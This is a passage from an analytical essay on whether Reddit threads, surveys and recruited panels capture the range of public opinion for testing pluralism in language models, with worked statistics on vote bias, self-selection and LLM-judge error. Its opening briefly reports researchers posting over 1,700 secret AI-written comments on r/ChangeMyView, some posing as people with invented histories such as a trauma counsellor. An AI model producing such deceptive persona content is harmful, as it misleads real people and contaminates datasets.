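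Even a small share of AI-written comments can matter if they are concentrated. In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Some accounts claimed a personal history, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor. A dataset built from those threads could include arguments from personal experiences that nobody had. Older data, such as the r/ChangeMyView posts from 2013 to 2015 that Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh used, avoid this problem but miss current debates.

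### How far votes measure agreement

Researchers often use votes to decide which comments to keep. Trager and colleagues required comments on US politics and everyday life to have a score of at least 10, and Nie and colleagues took the highest-scoring comments from each thread. Selecting comments by score would be a reasonable way to find widely shared views if readers voted independently.

In *Social Influence Bias*, a randomised experiment on a social news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether earlier votes influence later ones. Of about 101,000 comments posted over five months, the researchers randomly chose 4,049 to receive an immediate upvote and 1,942 to receive an immediate downvote, and left the rest alone. The first reader to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Because the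 researchers assigned the votes at random, comment quality can't explain the difference. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because other readers offset them with extra upvotes. A 25% increase would raise a comment's final score from 8 to 10, enough to pass the filter that Trager and colleagues used.

Muchnik and colleagues found a clear effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but couldn't detect one in economics. If Reddit is similar, votes might be a better guide to opinion in r/AskEconomics than in r/AskPolitics, both of which are in WildSCOPE.

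In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) tested how well final Reddit scores reflect people's preferences. Their online game showed players two images from the same subreddit, without their scores, and asked which one they preferred. About 50 players judged each of 400 pairs. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure rose to almost 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other was in the bottom half.

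The 68% probably understates how informative scores are, because players were often nearly evenly split, and no score can reliably predict the majority in such cases. But people may upvote a picture simply because they like it, whereas an argument also attracts votes for its jokes, its politics and its place near the top of the page. Most of the players probably came from Reddit too, so the game compares Reddit votes with Reddit users' tastes more than with the public's. A large difference in score is decent evidence that one comment was better liked than another, but a small difference, such as the ten-vote minimum in the extra check by Mundada and colleagues, is much weaker evidence.

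Verdicts have a similar problem because commenters can read one another's before writing their own. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, using 2,159 recruited adults and 135 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. Each participant read two dilemmas, gave a verdict on each and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit commenters agreed with them, and everyone answered again. Chen and colleagues call a judgment weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident.

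Without any information about other people, 5.3% of judgments weakened, compared with 15.9% among participants who saw how the commenters had split. The figure was 27.3% for those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Seeing the split also made some people more confident.

Suppose 100 people split 60–40 on a dilemma, and every weakened judgment was a change of verdict. The minority would lose 27.3% of its 40 people, or about 11, and gain 7.9% of the majority's 60, or about 5, making the split 66–34. The real change would probably be smaller, because many people only lost confidence. But Reddit users who see that they are outnumbered can also write nothing, which the participants could not do, and their silence would make a thread look more unanimous even if nobody changed their mind.

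Chen and colleagues measured disagreement from comments rather than votes because votes tend to concentrate on the majority or official verdict, and because Reddit provides only a running total, so nobody can reconstruct earlier scores. Counting comments is better for estimating how opinion divides, although it ignores everyone who voted without commenting.

### How often a thread misses a view

Some views will be missing even if nobody influences anyone. Suppose that 2% of people hold a view and that a thread has $n$ comments, each from a different person who comments independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them expresses the view is

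$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

which is 45% for 30 comments. Now suppose that people with this view are half as likely to comment as everyone else. Their share of commenters is no longer 2% but

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.98} \approx 0.0101$$

and the chance that the view appears in 30 comments falls to 26%.

| Independent comments | Holders comment as often as others | Holders comment half as often |
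|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Most threads are about as small as those at the top of this table, or smaller. Chen and colleagues found at least 50 usable verdicts on only 9,998 of the 102,998 r/AmITheAsshole posts they searched. Dilemmas in Russo and colleagues' dataset average 32 judgments after filtering. Repeat commenters further reduce the chance of including the view. If 30 comments come from 20 people, the chance is only 33%, even if the view's holders comment as often as others.

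Two percent may sound negligible, but it is about five million American adults.

### Why a bigger sample can stay wrong

Collecting more comments reduces the risk of missing a view, but it does much less for estimates of how many people hold one. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Let $G$ be a person's opinion, with 1 for support and 0 for anything else, and let $R$ be 1 if the person takes part and 0 if not. If $n$ people out of a population of $N$ take part, then

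$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G, \qquad f = \frac{n}{N}$$

The left side is the error, which is support among participants minus support in the whole population. On the right, $\rho_{R,G}$ is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to take part. The middle term depends on $f$, the share of the population that takes part, and falls to zero only when everyone takes part. The last term, $\sigma_G$, is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is largest (0.5) when people are evenly split and zero when they all agree.

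This is an identity, so it holds however people came to take part. The participants' average minus the population's average equals the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $f$. That covariance is $\rho_{R,G}\,\sigma_R\,\sigma_G$, and since $R$ is either 0 or 1, $\sigma_R = \sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing by $f$ gives the formula.

Now suppose that 2.5 million people from a population of 250 million take part, and that the correlation is 0.005. If the population is evenly split, the error is

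$$0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}} \times 0.5 \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. To find the random sample that would do equally well, set the squared error equal to $\sigma_G^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the expected squared error of a simple random sample of size $n_{\text{eff}}$. This gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho_{R,G}^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{0.000025} \approx 404$$

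So a sample of 2.5 million volunteers is about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. The usual margin of error for 2.5 million people would be about 0.06 points, roughly a fortieth of the actual error. If the correlation stays the same, doubling the number of volunteers raises the equivalent random sample only to about 816 people.

A small difference in participation rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005. In this example, 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of opponents take part. Meng estimated a correlation of about -0.005 for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. The gap on a discussion site could easily be larger, because people who care about a policy have far more reason to comment on it.

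### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely check for such errors in opinion data because nobody knows the true figure, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of US adults who had received a first dose.

In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated US COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points. An Axios-Ipsos poll with only about 1,000 responses came close to the official count. The two larger surveys had such narrow margins of error that they seemed to rule out the true value.

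With about 60% of adults vaccinated, a random sample of eight people would typically be off by about 17 percentage points, since $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 8} \approx 0.17$. Bradley and colleagues likewise concluded that the quarter of a million responses were about as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

Both large surveys had already adjusted their results for differences between respondents and the population. The Facebook survey used age and gender, and the Census Bureau also used education and race. Those traits didn't account for enough of what made vaccinated people more likely to respond.

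### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose half the commenters on car-free streets are graduates, compared with a third of adults, and that 60% of the graduate commenters and 40% of the others favour the policy. Weighting changes the estimate of support from 50% to ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 40%, or about 47%. This estimate is correct if the commenters in each education group think like the rest of that group.

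Weighting can't correct for differences between commenters and non-commenters within the same group. For example, weighting by education doesn't help if the people who comment are mainly those who have just lost a parking space, whether or not they went to college. Weighting also can't represent a group with no commenters, because there are no comments to weight. When a group has very few commenters, each one gets a large weight. If two of 30 commenters are over 65 but the true share is a fifth, each of them counts three times, and one person with unusual views can noticeably move the result.

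Pew also uses weights, but it starts with a random sample of postal addresses. It mailed two dollar bills visible through the envelope, and later sent another five dollars with a paper questionnaire to households that hadn't replied. The money gives people with no interest in the survey a reason to answer it. Even so, only 29% responded. A Reddit thread doesn't start with a random sample and has no way to draw in uninterested people, so weighting it would require far more correction.

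Reddit also doesn't record the traits needed for weighting, so researchers have to infer them. Waller and Anderson (2021), in *Quantifying Social Organization and Political Polarization in Online Platforms*, developed the best-known method for doing this at the community level. They used 5.1 billion comments from about 10,000 subreddits over 14 years. An algorithm positioned the subreddits in a space with many dimensions, placing two close together if they had similar sets of commenters, regardless of what those users wrote.

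For each trait, Waller and Anderson then picked two similar subreddits that differ mainly in that trait. They used r/AskMen and r/AskWomen for gender, r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups for age, and r/democrats and r/Conservative for partisanship. The line from one subreddit to the other gives a direction in the space. To make this direction less dependent on a single pair, the algorithm found other pairs with a similar difference and averaged the differences. A subreddit's score is its position along that direction, so a knitting subreddit scores closer to r/AskWomen if its users tend to comment in the same subreddits as r/AskWomen users.

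These scores were made to compare communities and follow political polarisation over time, and they suit that purpose. They are much less suitable for weighting individual comments. A score shows that a subreddit is further towards r/AskWomen than others, but not what percentage of its users are women. It also describes the community rather than the person, so a man who comments in a knitting community would count as female. The partisan scale has a further problem because it is based on people's choices about where to comment, which are part of the self-selection that the weights are supposed to correct.

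Errors in inferred traits limit the benefit of weighting, even if the method of inference is fairly accurate. Suppose 40% of men and 60% of women favour a policy, and half the population are women. In a thread with 80 men and 20 women, unweighted support is 44%, while the correct figure is 50%. If a researcher guesses each person's gender correctly 80% of the time, the group labelled "women" contains 16 women and 16 men, and 50% of them favour the policy. The group labelled "men" contains 64 men and 4 women, and 41% of them favour it. Weighting the two groups equally gives 45.6%, which removes only about a quarter of the error.

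Some biases are easier to correct than others. A researcher can give each account the same total weight, however often it comments, or collect equal numbers of comments from different subreddits. Neither step recovers comments that moderators removed or views that outnumbered users decided not to post.

### Listing views from a biased sample

A sample can be badly biased and still be useful for listing views. In the earlier example, 2% of people hold an opinion, and half as many of them express it as otherwise would. Among 2.5 million commenters, about 25,000 would still express it. A researcher who estimated the opinion's prevalence from that count would get 1% instead of 2%, but the opinion would be in the data. Listing views requires only that each one appear at least once, whereas estimating their shares requires people with different views to take part at the same rate.

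Discussion data therefore have an advantage for tests of Overton pluralism, but later steps can easily remove it. If a researcher keeps only the five highest-scoring comments in each thread, the dataset may leave out a view with 25,000 supporters across the site. Grouping can also merge a rare reason into a more common one, as happened to the protest argument in the compulsory voting example.

A single thread isn't a large sample either. By the table above, a researcher needs about 150 independent comments for a 95% chance of finding the 2% view, or about 300 if its supporters are half as likely to comment. Getting that many means pooling several threads on the same question. Pooling threads from one subreddit helps only if people with the missing view comment there. If delivery drivers never visit the cyclists' subreddit, ten more threads from it will still lack their objection to car-free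 streets, but one thread from a subreddit for drivers might include it.

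## Comparing discussion data with surveys and recruited participants

Researchers who need to know which population a dataset represents can choose the people first and then ask for their views, as national surveys and paid online panels do. But the researchers also have to choose the questions, and often the possible answers.

A survey's choice of answer options can hide a view as thoroughly as a biased thread does. Suppose a survey on car-free streets offers only two options, expansion or current access. If 50% of people want expansion, 20% want current access, and the 30% who want exemptions split evenly between the two, the result is 65% to 35%, with no sign that anyone wanted exemptions. A thread would probably include exemptions, but wouldn't show how many people want them.

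### How OvertonBench scores a reply

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 US adults for their benchmark, OvertonBench, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They matched the sample to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions, 15 on contentious political issues and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. Each participant answered three questions chosen at random, so about 60 people answered each one.

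For each question, participants wrote their view in 75 to 300 characters. They then read replies from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

The votes determine the viewpoints. An algorithm groups people who voted alike, tries different numbers of groups, and keeps the number that separates them most cleanly. This gave an average of 9.6 groups for the political questions and 7.1 for the others. A reply covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all $n$ questions:

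$$\text{OvertonScore}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Coverage}(M, x_i)$$

where $\text{Coverage}(M, x_i)$ is the share of viewpoints on question $x_i$ that model $M$'s reply covers.

The main advantage over PluralEval is that the people who hold a view decide whether a reply represents it, so an LLM judge doesn't need to match two differently worded texts. The cutoff for the average rating is still somewhat arbitrary. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, the average is 3.8 and the reply fails, although three of the five feel fully represented. The top three models stayed the same when Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried cutoffs down to 3.6.

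After adjustment for differences between questions, scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3 (the abstract gives the range as 0.35–0.41). Only Gemma's score differed reliably from the average of 0.39. A reply that satisfied exactly one group per question would score 0.17, and all eight replies pooled would score 0.69. The ranking depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked first on the political questions and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the other questions DeepSeek V3 ranked first and o4-mini second to last.

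### Viewpoints held by one person

With 60 people and up to 17 groups per question, some groups are tiny. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints, for a score of 0.50. Those four groups contained 6.8% of the participants, or four people, so each viewpoint belonged to one person. On gay conversion therapy, the same model covered two of 13 viewpoints, for a score of 0.15, but those two groups contained 82% of the participants.

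A group of one may be a person with a rare but considered view, or someone who voted carelessly on ten statements. Chance also has more effect on whether a small group's average rating reaches the cutoff. If people would rate a reply 3.5 on average, a single person will often give it a 4, while the average of 50 people will almost never reach 4. This may partly explain why models did badly on the prevalence-weighted score. Replies that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower.

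The small number of people per question also makes estimates of shares imprecise. With 60 people, the 61% figure for stricter gun laws has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A view held by 2% of the population has a 70% chance of appearing among 60 participants, no better than in a thread with 60 independent comments.

### Can a model stand in for the participants?

Repeating this study for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. For each prediction, Gemini received the participant's written view and their ratings of the other seven replies. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when using the mean of those seven ratings as the prediction, so Gemini added little to what participants had already supplied.

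The main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between automated and human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because seven of the eight models had essentially the same scores in both rankings. The researchers replaced the human ratings with automated ones for only one model at a time, then compared the resulting order of all eight with the human order.

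Suppose Gemini had put the remaining model in a random position each time. Moving one model by $d$ places adds $d^2 + d$ to the sum of squared rank differences, which averages 13.1 for random positions among eight. The average correlation would then be

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 13.1}{8 \times (8^2 - 1)} \approx 0.84$$

so 0.88 is only slightly better than chance. A stricter test compares the eight predicted scores directly with the eight human ones.

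| Model | Human score (rank) | Predicted score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 (1) | 0.299 (2) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 (2) | 0.262 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 (3) | 0.226 (6) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 (4) | 0.292 (3) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 (5) | 0.197 (8) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 (6) | 0.254 (5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 (7) | 0.329 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 (8) | 0.224 (7) |

The rank correlation between these columns is 0.26. It rises to 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moves from seventh place to first. The mismatch may not be entirely due to Gemini, because the human scores are so close together that a second human study might also put the models in a different order. The automated version may still help detect a large change in one model's coverage, but this evidence doesn't support using it to rank models. It also works only for questions that people have already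 answered, because it needs their texts and ratings.

### Turning survey answers into training examples

The Integrated Values Survey has far more respondents per question. Interviewers spoke face to face with 156,658 people in nationally representative samples from 92 countries and territories. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) converted some of the respondents' answers into training data for language models.

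They kept the 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions that were about what people ought to do or value. They dropped questions about perceptions, such as whether elections are fair, and about habits, such as attending religious services. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, keeping the national mix of sex, age and education. The margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 respondents, compared with about three for the national surveys, which typically have at least 1,200.

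Survey answers are too short to train a chatbot on directly, so the researchers used three language models to write training examples from them. For each respondent and question group, one of the models received the person's demographic profile, the questions and the answers. It then wrote five examples, each with a user's dilemma, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. The researchers used a second prompt to make the replies longer. The dataset has about 500,000 examples.

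PLURAL contains the survey answers of 2,000 people and half a million guesses by models about what those answers imply. For example, a woman in Brazil might have told the interviewer that family was very important to her and leisure was not. A model might then write a dilemma about whether to cancel a holiday to look after an aunt, with one reply in favour of cancelling and another in favour of going. The woman would not have seen the dilemma, given any of the reasons or chosen between the replies.

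Agarwal and colleagues checked whether differences between countries survived this process. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated replies, compared with 20% for guessing. The generated text also contains details of cultural settings, so the classifier might have used those as well as values. The researchers reduced this risk by using the difference between each preferred reply and the rejected one, which should remove much of what the two share.

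They also trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on the examples from each of the five countries. Each copy's answers moved closer to its country's profile from a separate survey of middle managers, with the average error falling by 16% to 28%. But the copies differed much less than the countries do, showing only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles.

### Questionnaires, ratings and concrete situations

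A person's general values may also poorly predict what they would want in a particular dilemma. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, could test this because they collected several kinds of evidence from the same people. For their dataset, Re³Culture, they recruited over 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in two standard values questionnaires, wrote principles of behaviour for particular topics, and ranked the values that mattered in concrete situations before answering questions about them.

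The researchers used one questionnaire to predict which of two values a person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model had to translate the participants' chosen values into the questionnaire's ten categories, and its mistakes would lower the figure. Still, priorities clearly changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and justice, but much less weight than self-direction on questions about their own life choices.

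PLURAL has this problem too, because it relies on a model to infer views on specific dilemmas from general survey answers. The problem may be smaller for PLURAL because some of its survey questions are quite specific, such as whether bribery can be justified.

Another approach is to recruit people to react to models directly. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had people from 75 countries talk with language models and rate the replies. The sample is less balanced than the number of countries suggests. Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 65% of the participants were white and over 40% were from the US or UK.

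Ratings are also hard to interpret as evidence of people's values. Yao and colleagues used a model to classify the reasons PRISM participants gave for preferring one reply in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the participant's values, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. Values probably influenced more choices than the 11.4% figure suggests, since people may not mention every influence. But someone who prefers a well-written case for car-free streets may still oppose them, whereas a commenter who writes "I'm against this because my mother can't walk from the bus stop" leaves little doubt about their position.

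Re³Culture also shows why the number of countries is a poor measure of diversity. On one of the questionnaires, the average distance between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures. Small groups have noisier averages, which could exaggerate the differences within a culture. But random subsets of participants stayed closer to their culture's full sample than demographic groups did, so noise is unlikely to explain all of those differences. A sample of young city residents from 20 countries could therefore miss much of the disagreement within each country.

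Yao and colleagues also asked participants separately for their own view and for what they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers differed. Researchers can specify in a survey which of these they are asking for, but a commenter who writes "you just don't do that to family" could mean either.

### The same dilemmas on and off Reddit

The most direct way to test discussion data is to give the same posts to people recruited elsewhere. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin and colleagues collected 369,161 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and gave 5,090 of them to 1,227 online workers, averaging 3.4 readers per post. The workers' verdicts correlated with Reddit's at 0.59, which the researchers took as evidence that Reddit's judgments generalise to the broader population.

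The true agreement is probably higher, because three or four readers give only a rough idea of what most workers would think. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts that Reddit users had supported, condemned and divided over. If the true share of condemning verdicts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Sampling 3.43 readers adds noise of (1/6)/3.43, or about 0.049. Even if workers and Reddit users had exactly the same views, the expected correlation would be only

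$$\sqrt{\frac{0.083}{0.083 + 0.049}} \approx 0.79$$

Dividing 0.59 by 0.79 gives about 0.74, so the two groups seem to agree fairly well, though far from perfectly, about which posts are worse. But the equal selection probably raised the correlation, since Reddit users condemn the author in only 31% of verdicts on average and a random selection of posts would probably vary less.

A correlation also can't show whether the shares themselves match, and a test of distributional pluralism depends on those shares. If workers were 15 percentage points harsher than Reddit users on every post, the correlation would be unaffected, but many close verdicts would flip. Reassuringly, weighting comments by upvotes made almost no difference to how Yudkin and colleagues ordered the posts (a correlation of 0.96 with unweighted counts).

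The researchers also tested whether the topics on r/AmITheAsshole are typical. A sample of 510 people, matched to the US census, described times when they had worried about being in the wrong, and other participants sorted these stories into the same 29 types as the Reddit posts. Across the types, the correlation between the sample and Reddit was 0.73 for frequency and 0.68 for how harshly people judged them. With only 29 types, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency correlation is roughly 0.50 to 0.87. The most common type in the sample was unintended harm, while on Reddit it was doing something unwanted to a person one has a relationship with. This is good evidence that the community covers many ordinary moral worries, but the two sets of verdicts concern different stories, so they don't show whether people outside Reddit would judge a given post the same way.

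Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to study social influence, but it allows another comparison between participants and Reddit users. The rates at which participants weakened their judgments when in the minority, when in the majority, and overall imply that about 59% of their initial verdicts matched the Reddit majority.

Of the 135 dilemmas, 105 had a minority of 30% to 50%, and the other 30 had a smaller one. If the minority averaged 40% in the first group and 15% in the second, participants who thought like the commenters would have matched the majority about 66% of the time. The recruited participants therefore seem to have agreed with the Reddit majority somewhat less often than the commenters did. The difference could come from where the participants lived or the age of the posts rather than from the platform. Only 39% of the participants lived in the US and 24% lived in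 South Africa, and the posts were at least five years old.

Direct comparisons like these appear to be scarce, and both use moral dilemmas. Comparing policy views would be more pressing, because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use Reddit and the gap in opinion could easily be larger than it is for moral dilemmas.

### Paid panels are self-selected too

Prolific's participants also chose to sign up, and matching them to the population on a few traits doesn't guarantee that they think like everyone else. The large vaccine surveys made similar adjustments, and their estimates were still far off. Some groups are barely represented on Prolific. Agarwal and colleagues also used it to recruit people to judge their trained models, but it had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and those they recruited elsewhere were disproportionately young and male.

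Panels have one major advantage over threads. People decide whether to join a panel, but in OvertonBench they didn't choose which questions they answered. Someone's opinion on gun control could therefore have little effect on whether they were among the 60 people who answered the gun control question, while commenters pick threads partly for their subject. In Meng's formula, the correlation between taking part and holding a particular opinion should usually be smaller for a panel, though there is no reason to expect it to be zero.

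Paying participants creates problems too, including AI-written text, which can contaminate recruited samples as well as discussion threads. Yudkin and colleagues discarded 40 of the 550 stories from their census-matched sample because they were too short or because the participant had used ChatGPT, which had produced identical accounts of a birthday party.

### Using threads for the list and people for the count

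The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) combines them by creating dilemmas from posts in five subreddits and recruiting Prolific participants of several nationalities. A researcher could do something similar for policy by collecting views on car-free streets from several communities, then asking a random sample of 1,000 residents which views they agree with. If the communities suggested exemptions and 30% of the sample agreed, that figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

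A view missing from every thread would still be missing from the list, unless the survey also let people write their own answers. OvertonBench goes further, since participants vote mainly on statements that other participants wrote. Cost limits this approach, because OvertonBench needed 1,208 people to get 60 opinions on each of 60 questions, while WildSCOPE has about 1,200 threads written by unpaid Reddit users.

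## Whether coverage scores measure what they claim to

Even when the views come from suitable people, a coverage score depends on how finely the researcher divides those views and how strictly a judge matches them to the model's answer. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people would score.

### How finely to divide the views

Suppose commenters give eight reasons for and against abolishing library fines, which fall into four broad views. Two models then answer the same question.

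| Broad view | Specific reasons | Model A includes | Model B includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fines hurt poor families most. Worried parents stop their children borrowing. | Both | Only the first |
| Returns | Fines bring books back sooner. Other readers wait less. | Both | Only the first |
| Money | The library needs the income. Collecting fines costs nearly as much as they raise. | Neither | Only the first |
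| Alternatives | Reminders would work better. So would blocking new loans. | Neither | Neither |

A covers four of the eight reasons (0.50) and B covers three (0.38). Measured against the four broad views, A still scores 0.50 but B scores 0.75, so the ranking reverses. Broad views can also hide one side of an argument. "Money" contains a reason to keep fines and a reason to abolish them, but B gets full credit for it by mentioning only the income.

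Neither list is wrong. A councillor might need only the four broad views, while a librarian would want all eight reasons. An automatic method makes this choice implicitly, and the models Nie and colleagues tested tended to split opinions too finely.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) show in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* how much the level of detail in scoring criteria can matter. They worked with MoReBench, in which an LLM judge checks a model's analysis of a moral dilemma against criteria written by philosophers. They used GPT-5.4 to find criteria that were tied too closely to one line of argument and to propose more general versions, which a second model reviewed. One criterion required the analysis to explain that refusing medication leaves a therapist "with an unclear path forward". Its replacement requires the analysis to address the practical implications of refusing.

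The process changed 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers did not change. The top three and bottom three models kept their places, but GPT-5.4 moved from ninth to fifth.

Zhu and Lazar regard the rewriting as a correction, because MoReBench's own instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet. That standard makes sense for a test of moral reasoning but is less suitable for a test of pluralism, because a view that most good answers include is rarely at risk of being left out.

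### What a lenient judge does to the scores

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a view that the answer doesn't contain, or miss one that it does. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse both for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the same formula applies to coverage:

$$C_{\text{measured}} = q_1 C + (1 - q_0)(1 - C)$$

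Here $C$ is the true coverage, $q_1$ is the share of included views that the judge recognises, and $1 - q_0$ is the share of missing views that it wrongly accepts. In their example, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of missing views and wrongly rejects 10% of included views.

| True coverage | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured coverage | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The judge inflates scores below 0.75 and lowers those above it. Differences between models also shrink to 60% of their true size.

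If the error rates are known, the formula can be reversed:

$$C = \frac{C_{\text{measured}} - (1 - q_0)}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

A measured coverage of 0.60 then becomes (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50. But people have to estimate the error rates by checking some of the judge's decisions. If they checked 100 included views and 100 missing ones, the corrected score would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, however many answers the judge had scored. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,800 checks. For comparison, the eight models in the human study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues differed by only about six points.

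The inflation could be larger in PluralEval. If 32% of its judge's accepted matches and 8% of its rejected ones were wrong, as in the earlier calculation, a measured coverage of 0.60 would mean a true coverage of 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.44.

### When the errors differ between models

A judge that is equally lenient towards every model preserves their ranking, as Mundada and colleagues point out, but uneven leniency can reverse it. Suppose that model A truly covers 0.55 of the views and model B covers 0.45, and that the judge never misses an included view. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of A's missing views, A's measured coverage is about 0.60. B scores higher than A if the judge wrongly accepts more than about 26% of B's missing views. At 40%, B scores 0.67.

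Differences of this size do occur. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used exam questions with known answers to measure how well judges assess different models, scoring them by Youden's $J$. This equals $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, so it is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when it judged answers from Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics the scores were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

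Fiedler also found that correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison worse. In one case, the correction produced a confident estimate that ranked the more accurate model below the other. Checking a separate sample of decisions for each model is safer but multiplies the human work.

A judge might favour one model's style for several reasons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges that compare pairs of answers and found that cheap judges strongly preferred longer answers, while the most capable ones did not. This is only indirect evidence about judges that match answers to views, but a longer answer also gives those judges more text in which to find a supposed match. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering a judge's criteria changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Judging answers against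 a list of viewpoints is a similar task, so researchers should at least vary the order of the list.

Coverage scores also depend on what the judge is asked. OvertonBench's automated judge predicts whether one person would feel that a whole reply represents their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a modified prompt because some of its models deliberately give several views in one reply. This is reasonable because someone who opposes car-free streets might feel poorly represented by a reply that gives their view only one of three paragraphs. But the two prompts measure different things, so their scores shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

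### What score people would get

Full coverage is the wrong ceiling for a small sample because a second group of people wouldn't reach it either. In the earlier example about car-free streets, commenters held five views in shares of 50%, 25%, 15%, 6% and 4%. If ten new commenters from the same population each express one view, they will on average cover

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{10}\right] \approx 0.71$$

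of the list, where $p_i$ is the share of commenters who hold view $i$. Thirty new commenters would cover about 0.91. Ten model replies with a coverage of 0.60 therefore fall 0.11 short of the human level, not 0.40.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured this kind of human baseline for three creative tasks: suggesting uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. For each task, they randomly split the human responses in half. One half was the reference set, and the other half, which had as many responses as each model produced, provided the human score. They repeated this with 50 splits.

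A program converted each response into numbers representing its meaning. A reference response counted as covered if at least one response from the other sample was close enough to it. The cutoff was the median distance from a reference response to its 15th nearest neighbour. The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at two temperatures.

| Task | Responses in each sample | People's coverage | Models' average | Best model setting |
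|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Unrelated words | 500 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Fan fiction | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

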